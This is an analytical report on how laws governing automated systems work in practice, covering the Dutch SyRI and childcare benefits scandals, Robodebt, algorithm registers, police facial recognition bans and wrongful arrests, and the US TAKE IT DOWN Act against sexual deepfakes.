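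The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions fear that some countries will use the new legislation to weaken their labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026).

Germany had not published a draft by the start of December, though the chamber that represents its states had called for one. The directive may not fit Germany's delivery business well, because platforms there use subcontractors. A rider who is already an employee of a small subcontractor gains little from being presumed an employee. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports requiring platforms to employ riders directly.

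Spain has more experience with a presumption of employment, which it introduced for delivery riders in 2021. Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo, the market leader, kept most of its riders self-employed until December 2024, when it announced that it would hire them, a day before its chief executive was due to testify in a criminal investigation into its employment practices. The law did eventually change Glovo's conduct, but it took more than three years and the threat of criminal punishment.

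### SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments can do more damage with automated decisions than most companies, because people can't switch to a different government agency. Under a 2014 law, the Dutch government created SyRI (System Risk Indication) to find welfare and tax fraud. It combined up to 17 categories of data, such as benefits, debts, housing and education, and flagged addresses for investigation. Cities used it in poor neighbourhoods, and residents did not learn that it had flagged them.

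On February 5, 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had disclosed so little about the risk model that neither the court nor residents could check it. The court did not decide whether the flags were automated decisions under Article 22. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The government had no money to repay, because a flag led to an investigation, not directly to a debt. The newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet caught a single fraudster.

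The childcare benefits scandal was much worse. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had made small mistakes or used a childcare agency under suspicion. The authority often reclaimed the whole benefit, so a family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid €100 of its own share might have to return the full €10,000.

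From 2013, a program that learned from past cases helped choose which applications officials would examine. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials received the high-risk files without being told why the program had selected them.

Several laws should have prevented this. Discrimination was illegal, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully. But the parents did not know about the program, so they could not challenge it. Even if they had known, Article 22 would have been hard to use, because an official made the final decision in each case. After the SCHUFA ruling, a parent could argue that officials drew strongly on the score, but the tax authority could reply that it used the score only to choose which files to check.

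The Netherlands' highest administrative court made the harm worse by accepting for years the rule that a parent who did not fully meet the requirements had to repay the whole benefit. It changed its position in October 2019, after the scandal had become public. The law failed to stop the discriminatory selection, and it also supported the demands for full repayment.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, which comes to at least €1.2 billion in total. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 and €3.7 million in April 2022. The second fine was for a secret blacklist of about 270,000 people. Both fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so they could not deter officials the way they might deter a company.

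### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used arithmetic, not AI. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claimed benefits. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would apply that average to the fortnights when she was on benefits and calculate that she had been overpaid. To disprove the debt, she would have to find payslips that could be years old.

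Social security law did not allow officials to establish a debt in this way. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan might need new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department accepted his rulings in those cases but continued to pursue everyone else. It did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a public ruling binding on every case.

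The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a local government worker, sued with the help of Legal Aid. The government stopped relying on averaging alone on November 19, 2019, and eight days later conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. The timing is good evidence that the lawsuit ended the practice, because ministers had defended the scheme for years despite heavy criticism.

By then the government had demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. A royal commission heard evidence linking the debts to suicides, and found in 2023 that officials had known of the legal problems. The government then agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

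### Prevention or late compensation

| Case | When the harm occurred | What stopped it | What the affected people received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | 2014–2020 | A human rights ruling | An end to the system, but no payment |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2005–2019 | Press and political pressure, then a change in court rulings | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent |
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | A lawsuit under social security law | Refunds of about A$751 million, plus compensation |
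| Uber's automated suspensions | 2018–2022 | Uber changed its system, for reasons that are unclear | Nothing from the fine |

In the three government cases, legal action mostly came after the harm. Automated systems can send thousands of demands before a court hears the first challenge, and each person sees only their own case. An agency can also settle with the few who challenge it, as Australia's did, and keep collecting from the rest.

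This comparison somewhat understates the law's effect, because schemes that officials dropped on legal advice never become scandals. Court rulings can also stop governments from repeating a scheme. Australia has not gone back to raising debts from income averaging alone. The Netherlands is a less clear case. A law that took effect in 2025, which critics call "Super SyRI", lets public bodies and some private companies pool data to fight crime and fraud, though with more safeguards than SyRI had.

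### Public registers and impact assessments

Algorithm registers and impact assessments are meant to expose risky systems before they hurt anyone. A register is a public list of the software that government bodies use. An impact assessment requires officials to consider in advance whom the software could harm. Three countries have some data on whether officials list their software or carry out the assessments.

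**The Netherlands** opened a national register in December 2022 but did not make it compulsory. In October 2024 the Court of Audit, which checks government spending, reported that 70 national bodies were using or testing 433 AI systems. Only 5% were in the register, and officials had not assessed the risks of more than half. In an earlier audit, the court found that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met basic requirements.

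**The United Kingdom** made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. The government had no full list of its systems, so nobody knows how many records there should have been.

**Canada** has required federal departments since April 2020 to publish an impact assessment before they use software to make or support certain decisions about people. In April 2024, a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools in federal use. Departments had published only 18 assessments by then. Many of the 303 tools did not need one, because the rule exempts older systems and tools that play no part in such decisions.

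None of these figures is a true compliance rate, because the Dutch register was voluntary, Britain had no count of its systems, and Canada's list included exempt tools. The Dutch audit comes closest to a useful measurement, because auditors asked each organisation what it used rather than relying on what it chose to publish. A register entry for the childcare program would have helped parents only if it had disclosed that nationality affected the score. No government has yet published figures showing whether registered or assessed systems make fewer wrongful decisions than other systems.

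## Police use of facial recognition: bans, limits and wrongful arrests

US police have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after facial recognition software pointed to them. More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology, and at least 15 states restrict it, but there is little data on whether these rules work. The best evidence comes from Detroit, where police ran 100 searches in 2023 and nine in 2025, after settling a lawsuit with a man they had wrongly arrested. London's police scan millions of faces a year, and the British government is still preparing a law specific to facial recognition.

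### How a search leads to a wrongful arrest

Most of the known cases followed a similar path:

1. A security camera films a thief, often from above or in poor light. A detective takes a still from the video and asks for a search.
2. The software compares the face with a database of police or driving licence photos and ranks the people who look most like it. It can return candidates even if the thief is not in the database.
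3. An examiner picks one candidate and gives the detective a name.
4. The detective shows a witness that person's photo among several others. The software chose this person for resembling the thief, and the others may look much less alike, so the witness is likely to pick the same face.
5. The detective treats the match and the witness as two separate pieces of evidence and makes an arrest.

A witness's identification adds little to a facial recognition match, because both the witness and the software can mistake an innocent person for a thief who looks similar. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records or an alibi, could expose the mistake.

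Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop. The employee who picked out Williams's photo was not there during the theft and had only seen the video, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, attribute at least seven such arrests to lineups that followed a facial recognition match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams.

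In other cases, an officer only compared two photos. Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Detectives did not check where she had been, though her social media posts would have shown she was in Oklahoma.

### How many cases there are

Yu and Wessler listed 14 wrongful arrests between February 2019 and August 2025. Their list leaves out Jason Vernau, whom the AI Incident Database includes among people wrongly arrested, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024. Adding these two gives 16. Other counts are lower. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at nine or more.

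The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because defendants who don't know that police used facial recognition cannot identify it as the cause of their arrest. A Washington Post investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database found that police often did not disclose that they had used the software. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU did not publicise her arrest until 2026. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence.

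The ACLU's list contains one to three wrongful arrests a year from 2019 to 2025, with no sign of a decline. It can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many searches US police run or how many arrests follow.

### City bans and how police got around them

San Francisco became the first large US city to ban police use of facial recognition in 2019, and Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, followed. On paper, a ban is the strongest of the US rules, because it prohibits the searches that produce false matches.

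But a city's ban binds only its own staff. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. The department acknowledged that the requests broke the rule, but the city imposed no penalty. In Austin, Texas, officers had received results from at least 13 searches that a neighbouring police force ran for them.

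These numbers are small compared with the 136 searches that Detroit police ran in 2021 alone. If the records are complete, the bans probably kept searches rare. But the bans may not have reduced searches, since San Francisco's police said they were not using the technology when the city banned it.

New Orleans had a more serious breach. The city banned facial recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 to let police search for suspects in violent crimes. Police had to send each request to a state centre and report their searches to the city council. Politico found that in roughly the first ten months, 15 completed searches produced six possible matches, three of them wrong, and one arrest.

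Meanwhile, police were using a much less restricted private system. Project NOLA, a non-profit organisation, ran more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent live alerts to officers' phones. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests since 2023, and that police had left them out of their reports to the council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April, while reporters were investigating. The official reports are therefore a poor basis for judging the 2022 rule, because they omitted most of the facial recognition that police were using.

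Private companies can also give police a match that no officer requested. Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system identified him (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran the search. A law that only limits searches by police would not have prevented either arrest.

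City bans also don't protect residents from police forces elsewhere. Kimberlee Williams, Angela Lipps and Randal Quran Reid were all arrested far from the police forces that sought them, so bans in their home towns would not have helped them. Officers in Georgia detained Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, where a sheriff's office had used Clearview AI's software.

None of the 16 known cases began with police in a city that had a ban in force. This is weak evidence that the bans work, because those cities hold only a few percent of the US population and would probably have had few cases even without bans.

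Virginia also relaxed a ban. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition without specific approval from the legislature, but a year later it replaced that rule with a law that allowed many kinds of search.

### Warrants and corroboration

Some states restrict when police may run facial recognition searches. Montana generally requires a warrant, and Massachusetts a court order, with exceptions for emergencies. These rules can stop officers from searching for protesters or out of curiosity, but they do less to prevent wrongful arrests. The mistakes that put Robert Williams in jail came after the search, which a judge might well have approved because there had been a real theft and police had a picture of the thief.

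Corroboration rules apply after police run a search. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, prohibits police from relying on a match alone to justify an arrest. Many police departments have similar policies, which treat a match as a lead that officers must investigate. But the ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had been warned to treat the match this way.

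The arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida shows that an officer can follow a rule requiring corroboration and still arrest the wrong man. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police defended the arrest by saying two witnesses had also picked him from a set of similar photos. If a lineup counts as corroboration, the rule does not prevent the most common mistake. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has followed Detroit in closing this gap.

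The US Constitution already prohibits arrests without good reason, and a recent ruling applies that principle to facial recognition. In November 2026, two years after Osorio went to jail, Judge S. Chad Meredith let him sue the detective who arrested him in Kentucky. Meredith held that police cannot make an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage, a defence that often protects officials from paying damages. Osorio still has to prove his case. If the ruling stands, officers elsewhere will have more reason to investigate before making an arrest.

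No published study compares wrongful arrests before and after any of these state laws.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and agreed to stricter rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce them until June 2028. Detroit police now have to follow these rules:

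- **Arrests.** A match is not enough for an arrest or a warrant request, even together with a lineup. Officers need other reliable evidence.
- **Lineups.** Officers may not put someone in a lineup just because the software picked them. The photo they show cannot come from the search, and the officer showing it must not know which person is the suspect.
- **Checks.** Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Their report must describe anything about the image that makes the result less reliable, and prosecutors must receive it if there are charges.

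Police may use facial recognition only to search for suspects in violent crimes and serious home invasions, a limit the city had introduced in 2019. Officers who break the policy can lose their jobs. The department also had to audit arrests since 2017 that followed facial recognition matches.

Detroit police ran 115 facial recognition searches in 2020 and a peak of 136 in 2021. They ran 100 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded nine searches in 2025 up to December 28. One produced a lead, and all nine pictures showed Black males.

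The department attributes the fall in searches to the new rules. The timing broadly supports that, though the police chief had already announced tighter policies in August 2023. His announcement followed the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The lawsuits and bad publicity may also have discouraged officers from running searches. A decrease in crime cannot explain much of the fall, since homicides in Detroit fell by only about a third between 2023 and 2025, while searches fell by 91%.

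Detectives could have shifted their requests to the Michigan State Police, which runs searches for local forces. Detroit's department told BridgeDetroit that its counts include those searches. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who quoted $1,000 for the records. Detroit's department also reported no policy violations in 2025, based on its own assessment.

The evidence that wrongful arrests have fallen is less certain. The ACLU lists three in Detroit between 2019 and 2023 and none since. At the earlier rate, about 1.5 more would be expected between the settlement and December 2026. If such arrests happen at random, there would be a roughly 23% chance of seeing none in that time even if the rate had not changed. Some cases also take years to become public. Detroit police say they keep no figures on arrests that follow facial recognition searches, and they could not immediately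 supply the audit results when BridgeDetroit asked for them.

But with only nine searches a year, Detroit police have far fewer opportunities to repeat the mistake that led to Williams's arrest. The city now has a binding rule and far fewer searches, and there is good though not conclusive evidence that the rule caused the fall. The settlement probably achieved more than an ordinary warning that a match is only a lead because the court can enforce it and its rule on lineups is detailed.

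### The EU's ban on live matching

Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist. The EU's AI Act has banned most police use of it in public places since February 2025. Governments may allow it for three purposes:

- finding particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack
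- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Police need approval from a court or independent authority for each use, though in an emergency they can start without it if they request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on people's rights.

The ban does not cover searches of recorded images, the kind that led to most of the wrongful arrests in the United States. The Act treats these searches as high-risk and will require police to get approval for many of them, but that requirement has been postponed until December 2027. Data protection and criminal procedure laws apply in the meantime.

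The distinction between live and recorded images may be hard to maintain. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, which at the time included Budapest Pride. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act. The Act counts matching after a short delay as live, so whether the critics are right depends partly on how quickly police process the images.

Few European police forces had gone beyond trials of live facial recognition before the ban, and there is no EU-wide count of its use. The ban may have prevented an expansion like Britain's, but there is no baseline for measuring whether use fell.

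### The growth of live matching in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned over three million faces in that period. In the calendar year 2025, the force scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 faces, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

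The Met recorded ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, none of which led to an arrest (BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*). The Met gives this as a rate of 0.0003% of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that are false matters more to people the police stop. Each of the 962 arrests must have followed an alert, so at most about 1% of alerts were false, which is still low. Officers at the scene can also compare the person with the photo and check their identity. US detectives often failed to make these checks for weeks or months.

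Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The likelihood of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time; if 40% were, about 1% of the time. Black people make up roughly 14% of London's population, though their share is higher in some of the areas where police use the cameras. The mix of people on the watchlist also affects the result.

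Searches of recorded images have shown clearer signs of bias. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested software that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the software wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says that in 2027 forces can start using a replacement that does not have this bias.

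#### The April 2026 ruling

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was passing London Bridge in February 2024 when a facial recognition camera matched him to a photo of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy in court.

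On April 21, 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the police's live facial recognition policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges held that the policy limits officers' discretion enough to satisfy human rights law. The policy allows live matching only at crime hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or when intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a location. A 2020 ruling went against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much freedom over whom to look for and where.

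The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, so the court did not decide either question. It also refused to consider expert evidence on how well the cameras work, because that did not affect whether the policy was lawful. The Met adopted the policy seven months after officers stopped Thompson, and the court did not examine the earlier version.

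#### The planned law

On November 4, 2026, the UK government announced a law that would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and guided by intelligence. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that persistently broke the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Two weeks later, the government had still not put the bill before Parliament. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail on how to measure proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans, and the Met planned to put fixed cameras in the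 West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

### Effects on crime

Police argue that limits on facial recognition let dangerous people escape. New York's police reported that their searches produced 2,510 possible matches in 2019, including 68 in murder cases. A possible match can give detectives a name when they have no other lead, but it does not mean the crime was solved.

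The most direct evidence on crime comes from a 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues in the journal *Cities*. They used differences in when police adopted facial recognition to compare 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020. Adoption was followed by lower rates of serious violence and homicide than would otherwise have been expected, and the researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. An earlier study of more than 1,000 cities by Johnson's team had linked the technology to wider racial gaps in arrests.

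The 2024 design is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but cities choose when to buy the software. A department that adopts it may also be hiring detectives or installing cameras, and those changes could reduce violence too. Knowing that a department had the software also doesn't show how often officers used it.

Britain's best-known result is from Croydon, in south London, where the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street furniture between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. That figure doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. The officers standing by to make arrests may also have deterred some offenders.

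A trial by Britain's railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, but produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At Croydon's rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 184 arrests. The benefit evidently depends on where police put the cameras and whom they include on the watchlist, so the arrests in Croydon are not a reliable guide to the results of wider use.

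In late November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies are delivering their intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). The planned expansion would allow a better test than Croydon's if police listed suitable hotspots and chose at random which ones received cameras first. Researchers could then compare crime in the hotspots that had cameras with crime in those still waiting for them.

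## Sexual deepfakes: punishing sharers and ordering removal

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main US law against sexual deepfakes, has led to a prison sentence and the seizure of four web domains. Nobody has yet shown that it has reduced the number of deepfakes. In the most careful study so far, posting on three forums mostly increased after the House of Representatives passed the Act, but the data end before the Act required platforms to remove anything. South Korea has a stricter law and has arrested many more people, but its figures don't show whether the harm has fallen either.

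### What the Act requires

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and its criminal part took effect immediately. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with software. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the person who posted it meant to cause harm or caused it, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

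The Act punishes publishing a sexual deepfake but not making one, so someone who runs a colleague's photo through a nudify tool and shows the result to nobody does not break it.

Since May 19, 2026, the second part of the Act has required platforms to remove images. It covers websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The victim, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that it is nonconsensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must "make reasonable efforts" to remove identical copies.

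Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "reasonable efforts". Platforms usually look for copies by turning each file into a short code, called a hash, and comparing it with the hashes of images they have already removed. The simplest hashes match only exact copies, so changing one pixel defeats them. Perceptual hashes also catch lightly edited versions, but the Act requires platforms to remove only identical copies. An abuser who crops an image may therefore force the victim to find it again and send another request.

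The FTC enforces the removal duty. Its guidance for businesses (FTC, 2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests would risk about $53 million. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform, so if the FTC is slow or does not act, they cannot use this law to enforce the 48-hour deadline.

### Prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. From December 2024 to June 2025 he sent at least six women harassing messages, including real and AI-made nude images of them, and he sent a fake sexual video of one victim to her co-workers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He also made sexual images of local children. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and on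 September 8 a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

The new crime accounts for little of that sentence. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* lists one count of publishing deepfakes, two of cyberstalking and one of producing child abuse imagery. The deepfake count carries at most two years under the Act, so the other crimes must account for at least 13 of the 15. Prosecutors could have sought a long sentence without the Act, but it did fill a gap because Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes.

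The case also provides little evidence about deterrence. Local police charged Strahler in January 2025 and again in April, and he continued to harass women after each arrest (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act was in force only for the last few weeks of his campaign, and he was unlikely to be paying attention to new federal legislation when he had already ignored two sets of criminal charges.

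Federal agents arrested two more people on May 20, 2026. The Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that a 51-year-old man from New Jersey published at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and that viewers opened the albums millions of times. It accuses a 20-year-old man from Texas of publishing about 113 albums depicting some 50 women, not all of them public figures. According to Beck, one album used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. Both men are presumed innocent unless convicted.

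Beck knew of no other federal defendants by July 2026, 14 months after the crime took effect. State prosecutors also bring cases under their own laws, so the national total is higher, but having only three federal defendants means the chance of a federal charge for posting a single deepfake is tiny. Beck thinks the Act is useful against the most prolific and persistent offenders but doubts it will reach someone who makes a few images of a former girlfriend. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warned that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute.

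The first conviction shows that prosecutors can use the law, which is the third of the five checks. Politicians have claimed more than one guilty plea can support. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored the Act in the House, said that predators had hidden behind screens while officials told victims nothing could be done, and that "Those days are over" (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026)).

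### Seizing websites

Seizing websites may help more victims than prosecutions do. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. It was the first time the government had used the Act to seize a domain. Italian police had told US investigators about the site, the Americans passed evidence to France, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

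A second operation in October targeted two domains belonging to NudeLeaksTeens, a business that sold hacked sexual images of young women and girls. French police arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running it, according to the Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). The warrant cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it also cited child abuse imagery, which was a serious crime long before 2025. *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026) reports that investigators had known about the sites since 2024. Investigators could probably have obtained a warrant without the new law, so the Act's contribution is clearer in the CFAKE case.

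The United States can seize some foreign-run sites because an American company, VeriSign, keeps the master list of .com addresses. Seizing the address cuts off visitors but doesn't delete images the owner has stored abroad. The owner can reopen the site under another country's domain unless they have been arrested, and police did arrest the owners in both of these cases. Nobody has published figures on where the sites' visitors went.

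### How fast images come down

The FTC first wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, on May 11, 2026, to remind them of the approaching deadline. When enforcement started, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no way to make them. The next day it warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the Act by having no removal process. The Act does not prohibit the tools themselves. The FTC's letter refers to "potential violations", so it is not a finding that any company broke the law.

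In September the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It appears not to have sued or fined any platform under the Act by early December. Six months is a short time for such a case, and large platforms may be complying. Without figures on requests and removals, outsiders can't tell whether platforms are complying or the FTC isn't checking.

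In 2024, before the law, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images of people who do not exist on X. They reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks.

Copyright law already exposed platforms to liability if they ignored a valid notice, but no federal law did the same for intimate images. The experiment was small and tested only X, but it is the best reason to expect the removal duty to work on mainstream platforms, which can act quickly when the law gives them a reason to. Repeating the test would show whether X now treats copyright and intimate-image reports alike.

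Victims described long waits before the 48-hour deadline took effect. Elliston Berry of Texas was 14 when a classmate made fake nude images of her in 2023. Her family said that Snapchat took about nine months to delete them, and acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz later introduced the Act. No survey of victims' experience under the deadline seems to have appeared yet. One is badly needed, because a platform's own records won't include people who gave up before completing the form.

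### Wrongful removals

The main objection to the removal duty is that platforms will delete lawful images. A company that wrongly keeps an image up risks a $53,088 penalty, but the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, as the law firm WilmerHale explains on Mondaq. Even if a moderator thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is valid, the expected penalty for refusing it could be as high as $531, far more than a single post is worth to the platform.

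Copyright law's removal system has drawn many questionable requests. In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban and colleagues examined a sample from more than 108 million requests. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the work in question, and more than a quarter raised other doubts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks two safeguards that copyright law provides: possible legal penalties for people who send false notices, and a counter-notice that the person who posted the material can file to have it restored.

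Adult performers are especially vulnerable, because a harasser could report their legal work as nonconsensual. Critics also fear political misuse. Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too", claiming that nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the new criminal ban but opposed the removal requirement, partly because it expected selective enforcement.

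Supporters reply that the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so it gives no valid ground for removing an ordinary political parody. A removal request must also be signed and identify the person depicted. Supporters add that wrongly removing a lawful picture is easier to undo than leaving a sexual deepfake up, because a platform can restore the picture a week later, but thousands of people may have saved the deepfake by then.

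That is a good argument for the deadline, but not for the lack of an appeal. Congress could let the person who posted an image appeal after it is removed, without making victims wait longer. This change is more urgent if many removals are wrongful, but there is no public count of them.

The ban on sharing sexual deepfakes has a stronger constitutional basis than the election laws that US courts have struck down. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images, largely because those laws protect privacy. That argument applies imperfectly to deepfakes, which show a real person's face but not their real body. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that people may possess AI-made child abuse imagery at home if no real child appears in it. That ruling does not protect someone who publishes a fake of an identifiable person.

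### Posting on three forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how the sharing of sexual deepfakes changed after two events in the spring of 2025. On April 28 the House passed the Act, which made it almost certain to become law. On May 5 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed, saying a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. The researchers treated the two as one event.

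The researchers followed three forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They withheld the names of two forums to avoid sending them visitors.

- **Site A** is a pornography forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for deepfakes. Its rules limit that section to adults with some public profile.
- **Site B** is an image board whose users tag their own posts. The study looked at the tags for AI-generated images, fakes and celebrities.
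- **4chan** is an anonymous message board. On its "Adult Requests" section, people ask others to find or make sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

The researchers compared each section with a synthetic control built from pornographic sections of the same forum that were not devoted to deepfakes.

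| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
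| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The 737 extra posts on Site A equal nearly half of its deepfake section's weekly average over the whole study, which was about 1,570 posts. On Site B, the extra AI-generated posts were about 11% of the weekly average.

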